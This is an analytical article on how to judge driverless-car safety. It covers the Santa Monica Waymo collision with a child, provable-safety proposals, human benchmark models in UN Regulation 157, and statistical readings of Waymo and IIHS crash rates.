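| Car's speed when the child appears | Its speed when she reaches its path | Distance it still needs to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 m/s (5 mph) | 0 | 0 |
| 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | 4.6 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 5.5 m/s | 2.2 m |
| 11.2 m/s (25 mph) | 9.1 m/s | 5.9 m |

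If the child steps in front of the car within the distance in the last column, the car hits her unless she gets clear first. Beyond that distance, she is safe. The distance increases with the car's speed.

People drive past parked cars much faster than 2.1 m/s. Even a 15 mph school speed limit permits more than three times that speed. A driver who needs longer than half a second to react could not meet the condition at any speed. Careful drivers slow down or move over where children are likely to run out. If there is room to leave 3 metres between the parked cars and its path, the car could travel at 5.6 m/s rather than 2.1 m/s.

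### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has published preliminary findings based on video from the car and a school camera.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school at about 8:30 am. It turned left onto a street where five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front, and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She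 had come from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver hits her at about 14 mph. If both brake at 7 m/s², the modeled driver starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car did.

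Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also criticised RSS, objects that the comparison starts too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful driver would have reacted to the school, the children and the stopped vehicles before the girl came into view. He writes that a child appearing from between vehicles at drop-off time is "not an exotic, unexpected event". In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

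Simple physics supports Koopman's point that the speed beforehand matters. Under steady braking, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the distance in which a car slows from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop it completely from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

If the Waymo had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 metres earlier, and the girl had appeared at the same distance ahead, it would have stopped just short of her. This holds for any constant braking rate and any reaction time, as long as they are the same at both speeds. Assuming the car took 0.2 seconds to react, the human in Waymo's comparison, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time from 12 mph. Waymo's figure of 14 mph shows the benefit of quick reactions at a given speed, but not how fast an attentive human would have been driving.

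Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the nearby school and the children present (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency is also looking at how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. It has asked Waymo how often its cars drive through school zones and how they recognise groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers.

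Neither agency has announced a conclusion. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. On 9 November 2026, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* mentioned the NHTSA investigation but reported no outcome.

The main subject of that article was a new NHTSA query about Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. A bus can hide a child just as a parked car can, but the law requires drivers to stop when a bus flashes its red lights. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to make its cars stop. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said the update was complete. In one incident in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

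### Provably safe "modulo assumptions"

David Manheim (2024) argues that engineers could still build a provably safe car if they state such assumptions openly. His essay, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, responds to critics who consider proofs useless for machines in the physical world. The plan has four parts:

1. The car's software runs on a small operating-system core that is provably free of certain faults, such as deadlocks, and has a guaranteed maximum running time.
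2. Engineers estimate how often the sensors fail to identify a car or a person, using known failure rates, error detection and redundancy.
3. RSS defines what the car must do to avoid causing an accident.
4. A neural network may drive, but simple, verified code blocks any command that would break the rules.

Together these would give a car a provable limit on its risk of causing a crash, if the assumptions are right. Manheim doesn't count harm that others cause. He notes, for instance, that we would not blame a human driver for missing a stop sign that someone had hidden.

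Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that the plan follows standard safety engineering, which works well for brakes and engines but is hard to extend to perception. Engineers can measure how often a network makes mistakes in familiar conditions, but Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that it will detect when something is unlike anything in its training data. He raised the same problem for predicting how toddlers, kangaroos and people on new kinds of vehicle will move, and concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

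Manheim agreed with this as a general claim but denied that it affects his narrower aim of cars that don't cause accidents. His reply is convincing when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably, since the rules can assign the blame elsewhere, but less convincing when the car's perception fails. A car that fails to recognise a child in plain view and hits her has caused the accident. The second part of the plan needs a reliable estimate of how often this will happen, which the failure rate of the camera hardware does not provide.

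Another critic, Oliver, attacked the use of RSS. The essay originally said that cars following the rules would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. Oliver pointed out that a car might misread the road layout, or that the road might be more slippery than the car assumed. He also argued that a car could satisfy RSS while driving recklessly near pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. Manheim changed "have" to "cause", added exceptions, including one for pedestrians who jump out away from a crossing, and pointed out that RSS requires a car to be cautious in residential streets and able to brake without coming within 50 centimetres of a pedestrian.

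The change of wording makes the claim defensible, but the claim now depends heavily on what counts as causing a crash. One commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city could have salted. The Santa Monica case raises a similar problem, because the guarantee has an exception for pedestrians who jump out and so doesn't cover the girl's crossing, while NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been more cautious. Another commenter noted that the published RSS rule on blocked views mentions children in a school drop-off zone, so RSS does call for extra care there. How much care depends on how fast the designer assumes a hidden child may run out.

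A reader also objected to the fourth part of the plan, expecting the verified code to either restrict the car too much to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that most RSS rules need only simple checks on speed and distance. This is true of following another car, but he conceded that the rule requiring the car to avoid any avoidable crash is the hardest, and he left it out of the guarantee. One example of the problem the reader feared is the simulated car that stopped in the oncoming lane because its guard found no acceptable way forward.

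Dietterich suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", which Manheim added to the title. Dietterich also proposed measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce the assumptions. For blocked views, the assumption can be a single number, the top speed of anyone who might step out. A car that passes parked vehicles at 17 mph, with the same 1.5-metre gap, brakes and reaction time as before, is provably passively safe only if nobody comes out faster than 1.2 m/s, which is slower than most people walk.

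## Deciding which human driver to compare with

Human drivers have no proof of safety either, and many of them pass parked vehicles faster than 17 mph. Companies and regulators therefore often accept an automated car as safe enough if it is at least as safe as a human driver. This standard, *human-level safety*, is incomplete until someone chooses which human drivers to compare the car with, which harm to count, and the unit to count it over. The same car can be safer than one kind of driver but not another, and its crash record can look good per mile but poor per passenger trip.

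### Candidates for the human benchmark

The *human benchmark* is the human driving performance that an automated vehicle is compared with. The simplest choice is to include everyone who drives in the area, even people who are drunk, half asleep or reading messages. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used this benchmark to compare Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same cities.

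Waymo uses a stricter benchmark in some of its own tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", a model of a sober driver who is already watching the hazard as it develops. Its response times come from data on human drivers, but no one drives this way all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something. Waymo also simulates the model braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best outcome, whereas a person has to choose one without knowing how it will end.

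In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the road user who had to respond to someone else's surprising move. The sample leaves out the conflicts that ordinary drivers handled well enough to avoid a death, so the result does not show that NIEON is 84% safer than the average driver.

Waymo has a stake in how researchers model human drivers. Four Waymo employees co-wrote *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), and the company funded part of the research at Delft University of Technology. Publishing the models at least lets outsiders test them.

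Regulators usually use a "competent and careful" human driver as the benchmark. The phrase appears in *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. In June 2026 a UN body adopted rules for automated driving in general, and UN News (2026) reported that these also require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver.

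None of these phrases specifies a level of performance. A proposed text for the new UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats "competent and careful" as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no method would count as better than the others. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard by comparing their systems with quite different drivers.

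### How Regulation 157 decides what a driver could have avoided

Regulation 157 forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and an annex describes two simulated drivers that engineers can use to decide which collisions were preventable. The automated system must avoid any crash that the simulated driver avoids. A situation in which the simulated driver crashes counts as unpreventable, although a separate clause still requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can.

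The models cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. In a cut-in, the first model works like this:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane without causing any reaction.
2. Once it goes further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
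3. The driver brakes only if the *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and a car doing 15 m/s moves into its lane at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s. After the other car leaves its wandering zone, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the brakes act and by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up. By then the closing speed is 7.7 m/s, so the gap that the simulated driver needs is

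$$11.5 + 5.5 + \frac{7.7^2}{2 \times 7.6} \approx 21 \text{ metres}$$

The second model represents a driver who anticipates. It compares the time the other car needs to come across with the time the automated car needs to get past:

$$\frac{\text{sideways distance}}{\text{sideways speed}} \;<\; \frac{\text{gap} + \text{length of both cars}}{\text{closing speed}} + 0.1$$

If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and each car is 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, the other car needs 1.7 seconds to come across and the automated car needs nearly 3 seconds to pass. The model therefore registers a risk as soon as the sideways movement begins, and starts braking 0.75 seconds later. It brakes harder when the gap is shorter, up to a limit of 6 m/s², which it reaches here.

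| Simulated driver | Starts braking after the other car leaves its zone | Hardest braking | Gap needed at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² | 21 m |
| First model, reacting half a second sooner | 0.65 s | 7.6 m/s² | 16 m |
| Second model | 0.38 s | 6 m/s² | 14 m |

If the gap is 18 metres, the first driver hits the other car at a relative speed of 6.7 m/s (24 km/h), while the second avoids it despite having weaker brakes. The collision is therefore unpreventable under the first model but preventable under the second. The annex offers both models as guidance and does not rank them.

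### Testing the models against real drivers

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested whether either model drives like a competent and careful person. The researchers took 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers on their everyday journeys. In each case, another car cut in sharply and the volunteer braked in time. They reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each model respond instead.

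With no response, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The first model crashed in three of those 24. It braked in 34 events, later than the volunteer in 27 of them, and its median delay across all 34 was half a second. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

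The first model's weakness is that its simulated driver reacts after a fixed delay, whereas people react faster when a situation is more urgent. If a car swerves across at 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s, it enters the automated car's path about 0.7 seconds after leaving its wandering zone, and the simulated driver starts braking almost half a second later. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast.

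Using only near-crashes favours the human drivers because it leaves out those who crashed, but the effect is probably small. The researchers' original search included crashes, and only three of the 685 cut-in events it returned were crashes. Leaving out distracted drivers also favoured the humans, but a competent and careful driver is not supposed to be distracted. The volunteers were not an elite group, since two-thirds were under 35. A more serious limit is that all 38 events were of one type, so the results don't cover the other two situations in the annex.

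Errors in the two models have opposite effects. If the simulated driver reacts too slowly, it has crashes that ordinary people avoid, so a system could match the benchmark and still be dangerous. If it brakes at every small movement in the next lane, the test is too strict, because it avoids collisions that a careful person could not have seen coming. A system that copied such a driver would also annoy its passengers and confuse the drivers behind.

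The outcome also depends on how engineers describe a situation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) ran the regulation's models on recorded traffic and on simplified versions of the same events, and the simplification changed the outcome. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an estimate of how likely a skilled, attentive driver is to fail. This better reflects the uncertainty in borderline cases such as the 18-metre gap, but it still depends on a realistic model of that driver.

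Olleja (2026) writes in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* that nobody has yet confirmed that the regulation's models represent competent and careful drivers, and suggests that a model's criterion for the start of a lane change should take into account the other car's sideways speed.

### What to count, and over what distance or time

Both NIEON and the regulation's models start from a conflict that already exists. A car's overall rate of harm also depends on how often it gets into conflicts:

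$$r = \sum_s f_s\, p_s$$

Here $f_s$ is how often the car meets situation $s$ per mile, and $p_s$ is the probability that the situation ends in harm. A simulated driver provides a benchmark only for $p_s$. Suppose human drivers meet four dangerous cut-ins per 100,000 miles and crash in 10% of them, while an automated car meets ten, because it leaves gaps that tempt other drivers, and crashes in 5%. The automated car is half as likely to crash in each cut-in, but it meets so many more of them that it has 25% more of these crashes per mile.

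Koopman's objection that Waymo's analysis of the Santa Monica collision started too late is an example of this problem. Olleja distinguishes crash avoidance (escaping a conflict) from conflict avoidance (staying out of one). A benchmark that measures only crash avoidance gives no credit for conflict avoidance.

An overall rate has the opposite defect, because good results in common situations can hide terrible ones in rare situations. Kusano and colleagues therefore group their test scenarios by type of conflict and by who else is involved, and require Waymo's system to do at least about as well as NIEON in each group. They don't require it to outperform NIEON in every scenario, which they consider impractical. They also don't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so the results can't be combined into a crash rate.

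A car can rank as safer or less safe than a human driver depending on which harm is counted. A cautious car that other drivers often bump from behind may have more crashes than a human driver but fewer deaths. Regulation 157's models show only whether a crash happens, while Waymo's tests also estimate serious injuries. Under Sweden's road-safety policy, which is also called Vision Zero, mistakes and crashes are expected but no death is acceptable, so a comparison based on it would count deaths and serious injuries. People care most about deaths, but deaths take the longest to measure. Yoshida and Koopman wrote in their 2026 essay *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that the industry needed hundreds of millions more miles of driving to know whether robotaxis save lives.

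The choice of unit can also distort the comparison. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles set a target for accidents per hour, to keep speed from influencing the result. But if two vehicles each crash once per million kilometres, and one averages 20 km/h and the other 40, the slower one has half as many crashes per hour, even though its passengers run the same risk on any given journey.

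Crashes per mile can also be a misleading measure for taxis, because empty cars add miles without carrying passengers and can still hit people. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than ride-hailing cars with drivers. If a fleet had 10% fewer crashes per mile but drove 15% more miles to serve the same trips, it would have 3.5% more crashes per trip.

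### Three fleets

The numbers below are invented. They give injuries per 100 million miles for two human benchmarks and three automated fleets.

| | Vehicle occupants | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 80 | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| Sober, attentive driver | 32 | 5 | 3 | 40 |
| Fleet A | 16 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Fleet B | 48 | 7 | 5 | 60 |
| Fleet C | 20 | 5 | 12 | 37 |

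**Fleet A** injures 80% fewer people than the average driver, but three of its 20 injuries happen because its cars sometimes turn onto tram tracks and stop there, which no attentive human would do. The fleet easily beats both benchmarks on total injuries but fails the rule against foreseeable and preventable collisions. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests might not reveal the problem, since they cover conflicts that other road users start.

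Taking Fleet A off the road would be a mistake if people then drove the same miles themselves, because there would be 80 more injuries for every 100 million miles. The fault still needs fixing, and until the operator has fixed the software, it can keep the cars away from streets with tram tracks and lose little of the benefit. The operator should also not assume that the figure of three will hold elsewhere, because every car in the fleet has the same fault and the number could be far higher in a city with more trams.

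**Fleet B** is safer than the average driver and 50% more dangerous than a sober, attentive one. Whether it prevents injuries depends on whose driving it replaces. Suppose that impaired or distracted people drive 10% of all miles and everyone else drives like the attentive benchmark. The impaired group must then cause 640 injuries per 100 million miles to bring the average up to 100. If a share $q$ of the miles that Fleet B replaces would have had an impaired driver, the fleet reduces injuries when

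$$40 + 600q > 60 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \tfrac{1}{30}$$

A robotaxi service that mostly takes people home from bars would easily be safer than the drivers it replaces. A service that mostly replaces sober professional drivers might not be, and it would then injure more people than those drivers would have, while still beating the average driver in published comparisons.

Fleet C beats both benchmarks on total injuries but injures 50% more cyclists than the average driver. A rule based on totals would accept it, but an acceptance rule like Waymo's, which is applied to each group of road users separately, would reject it. Anyone who cares only about the number of injuries should prefer Fleet C to human drivers. But its passengers chose the service and get most of the benefit, while cyclists bear more risk than before without having chosen to. This seems a strong reason to demand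 a fix, particularly as cyclists have no car body to protect them.

Checking each group separately needs more data, though. A fleet exactly as safe for cyclists as the average driver would still, by chance, injure 12 or more of them in about 11% of 100-million-mile periods. A regulator who divided the record into enough groups would nearly always find one that looked worse.

### Is beating the average driver enough?

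The case for accepting any net reduction in harm is that the alternative is more human driving. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, points out that human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year on American roads. He argues that the standard should be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags. European policy discussions include a similar idea, *positive risk balance*, which Olleja describes as requiring that automated driving reduce harm, or at least not increase it.

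This argument is hard to answer when the choice really is between the automated fleet and the drivers it would replace. It is weaker as a general rule, because the word "net" hides the question that Fleet B raises. The comparison with seat belts is also imperfect, because an automated system takes over the responsibility for driving carefully, which a seat belt leaves with the driver.

People who consider the average driver too low a bar base their argument on this difference. A sober, careful driver who hands control to a system that is only as safe as the average driver puts themselves and everyone in the car's path in more danger. Many of the crashes in the human average also result from illegal conduct such as drunk driving, and it seems odd to credit a machine for avoiding it. Streetsblog goes further and calls even "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard", citing an estimate that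 car drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

The usual reply is that more people die while engineers work to reach a higher bar. If Fleet B waits five years to match the attentive driver, the drunk drivers it would have replaced stay on the road for those five years. Making NIEON a legal minimum would also be a problem because it would hold machines to a level that no human maintains. On balance, the stricter benchmark makes most sense as a target for design and for judging individual situations, where it shows what an attentive driver could have done. The average of the drivers a fleet replaces is the right comparison for estimating how many people it will save.

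Koopman rejects the assumption that either comparison could settle the matter. Yoshida and Koopman call low rates of crashes and deaths "table stakes", a condition for being in the game at all. They also want an automated car to avoid reckless driving, even when it is lucky enough not to hit anyone. British police guidance, which they cite, counts mistakes such as running a red light by accident, braking unnecessarily and turning into another vehicle's path as careless or dangerous driving, and the law doesn't wait for an injury. Their other criteria concern the operator as much as the car:

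- It explains why each incident happened and shows whether the fix worked.
- It states openly which decisions remote staff make.
- Its cars recognise unfamiliar situations early enough to stop safely and ask for help.
- It does not rely on human supervisors to do things that people do badly, such as staying alert through hours of monotony.

Adkins would reply that regulators should judge these vehicles by consistent data over millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". He is right that people can easily film a strange manoeuvre but not a crash that didn't happen. A standard based on public embarrassment could also keep a life-saving fleet off the road because its driving looks foolish.

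But many of the incidents on Koopman's list are evidence about the risk of future crashes. If robotaxis pass stopped school buses 100 times and hit nobody, the risk of hitting a child could still be as high as 3% each time. A human driver with that record would lose their licence long before the danger was visible in injury statistics. The assessment should include such conduct for the same reason that traffic law punishes it in people.

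It is less clear how to weigh such conduct against lives saved, since nobody has proposed how many illegal passes of a school bus would offset one death avoided. Britain's Act avoids the question by setting two aims, that the vehicles meet a careful and competent standard and that roads become safer overall. If the careful and competent driver performs like the sober, attentive one in the table, Fleet B could make roads safer overall but could not meet the standard.

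## Measuring whether driverless cars have reached it

Crash records mainly test the second of the two aims in Britain's Act, that roads become safer overall. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so most comparisons use the average driver. Nearly all the comparisons in the United States are about Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo publishes its driverless miles and other operators don't.

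### From crash reports to a rate

A crash rate is a number of crashes divided by a number of miles. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, while the human crashes come from police records. The two sources cover different roads and different kinds of crash, so researchers have to align them:

1. They choose an outcome that both sources record, such as an injury or an airbag deployment. Until June 2025 companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, which human drivers rarely report to anyone.
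2. They keep only the types of road that the fleet uses. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and leaves out freeways.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where the fleet drives most.
4. They add an estimate of the human crashes that police never heard about.
5. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes, on both sides.

For the third step, Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile. Let $w_c$ be the share of Waymo's miles in cell $c$, where human drivers had $C_c$ crashes in $M_c$ miles. The human benchmark is then

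$$r_H = \sum_c w_c\,\frac{C_c}{M_c}$$

Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times in the city centre, and drive three-quarters of their miles in the suburbs. They average three crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of five, which weights the suburban and central rates by where the fleet drives. In Waymo's data through July 2024, this weighting raised the human rates by 18% to 29%.

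The fourth step applies only to the count of all injury crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of these go unreported, so the correction divides the reported number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo doesn't correct the counts of serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so any human crashes missing from those records make human drivers look safer than they are.

The last step prevents the common mistake of counting crashes instead of the vehicles in them. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 vehicles in crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad relative to human drivers.

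### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo's newest release, announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the average human driver would have over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

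| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Injury crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −90% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | −100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | −100% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −95% |

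Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes mainly because its benchmark is high. The 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta is weak evidence, because the benchmark predicts only about two such crashes there, and a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have none about 15% of the time.

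The size of the reduction also depends on corrections to the benchmark. Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 the benchmark predicts. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would predict about 700, and the reduction would be 74%. Removing the location weighting as well would leave a reduction of about 66%, assuming the weighting still raises the benchmark by 29%. There are good reasons for both corrections, but even without them the fleet has far fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts.

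### The IIHS study

For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. This let them avoid estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

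Those cars had driven 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human-driven vehicles in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes. It was unknown whether another seven crashes had caused injuries. If all seven had, the reduction would be about 72%.

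The ratings are subjective, but data on police involvement support them. The reports recorded it for 16% of the crashes rated "no", 42% of those rated "maybe" and 68% of those rated "yes".

A more serious problem is that the companies write the descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify such reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model identified this from the description in only seven. Human readers may do better, but they depend on the same texts. Waymo also supplied the mileage for the IIHS study, so only the institute's reading of the crashes is independent.

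### Why the two sources disagree about cities

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but about 4% higher in Austin. Waymo reports large reductions in injury crashes in all four cities.

The Austin result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anything from 87% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 38 times as far in Austin.

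San Francisco is harder to explain by chance, since the study counted 25 crashes there. The main reasons for the difference are:

- The 35% covers all crashes that a reasonable person would report, most of which injured nobody. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data give a reduction of 76%, though from only five crashes.
- The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use.
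- Waymo corrects for unreported injuries. Together with the weighting, this helps explain why its human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27.
- According to Waymo, Californian police records systematically miss crashes that cause only property damage. This makes human drivers look safer in any comparison that includes such crashes.

Waymo's benchmark seems the better match for a taxi service in a dense city, but it depends on more adjustments. Even in a deliberately unfavourable comparison, between Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 and the uncorrected IIHS figure of 1.27, the fleet's rate would be 47% lower.

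### Three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58

Waymo's most impressive figure, a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, is based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than the benchmark predicts, or about 3 instead of 58.

To see how much of this could be luck, suppose that crashes happen independently and that the fleet's true average over this distance is μ. The probability of exactly $k$ crashes then follows the Poisson distribution:

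$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

The upper end of a 95% interval is the average at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the average at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$e^{-\mu_U}\left(1+\mu_U+\frac{\mu_U^2}{2}+\frac{\mu_U^3}{6}\right) = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu_U \approx 8.77$$

$$1-e^{-\mu_L}\left(1+\mu_L+\frac{\mu_L^2}{2}\right) = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu_L \approx 0.62$$

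Dividing both by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Luck cannot plausibly explain the whole difference, since a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer such crashes less than once in 10²⁰ tries.

The interval accounts for chance but not for crashes missing from the count. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police report does, and it marks a case "unknown" until it has that report. Its Phoenix figures correspond to one serious crash, but at least two crashes in the area may qualify. One killed a motorcyclist in Tempe in September 2025. In another, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an SUV hit a stopped Waymo at high speed in Scottsdale in June 2026, and the SUV's driver was hospitalized with serious injuries.

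Recent crashes are the most likely to be missing. The 92% reduction that Waymo reported through December 2025 also corresponds to about three crashes, so the count seems not to have risen over the next 100 million miles, for which the benchmark predicts more than 20. The fleet may have done that well, but some police reports may still be missing. If five more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86%.

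### What the miles show about deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far automated cars must drive to demonstrate that they are reliable. Their best-known answer is 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the inputs, which are a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence of 95%. If a fleet has death rate $r$, the probability that it drives $n$ miles without a death is about $e^{-rn}$. For a fleet no better than human drivers, this falls to 5% when

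$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Waymo's fleet has driven almost that far, but not without deaths. By June 2026 its cars had been in at least two fatal crashes:

- In January 2025 a crash involving several vehicles killed one person in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents for lawyers and researchers.
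- In the Tempe crash, the motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and was thrown into the path of another car, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes. The federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists no driver in the Waymo.

A third came in August 2026, after the period the data cover. Police told CBS News that a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

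With two deaths, the same test needs 578 million miles, because over any shorter distance a fleet with the human death rate would have two or fewer deaths more than 5% of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, that would happen about 43% of the time, so on this benchmark the record is almost no evidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers.

But 1.09 is a national figure that includes motorways and counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS data are a closer match, with 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would be expected to have been in six fatal crashes, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. This is some evidence that the fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, but if it had been in one more by June,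 the comparable figure would be the 15% chance of three or fewer.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. Instead, it cites its own simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. The large fall in serious injuries also makes a fall in deaths likely, but neither the simulations nor the injury figures measure deaths.

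### Billions of miles, and new software

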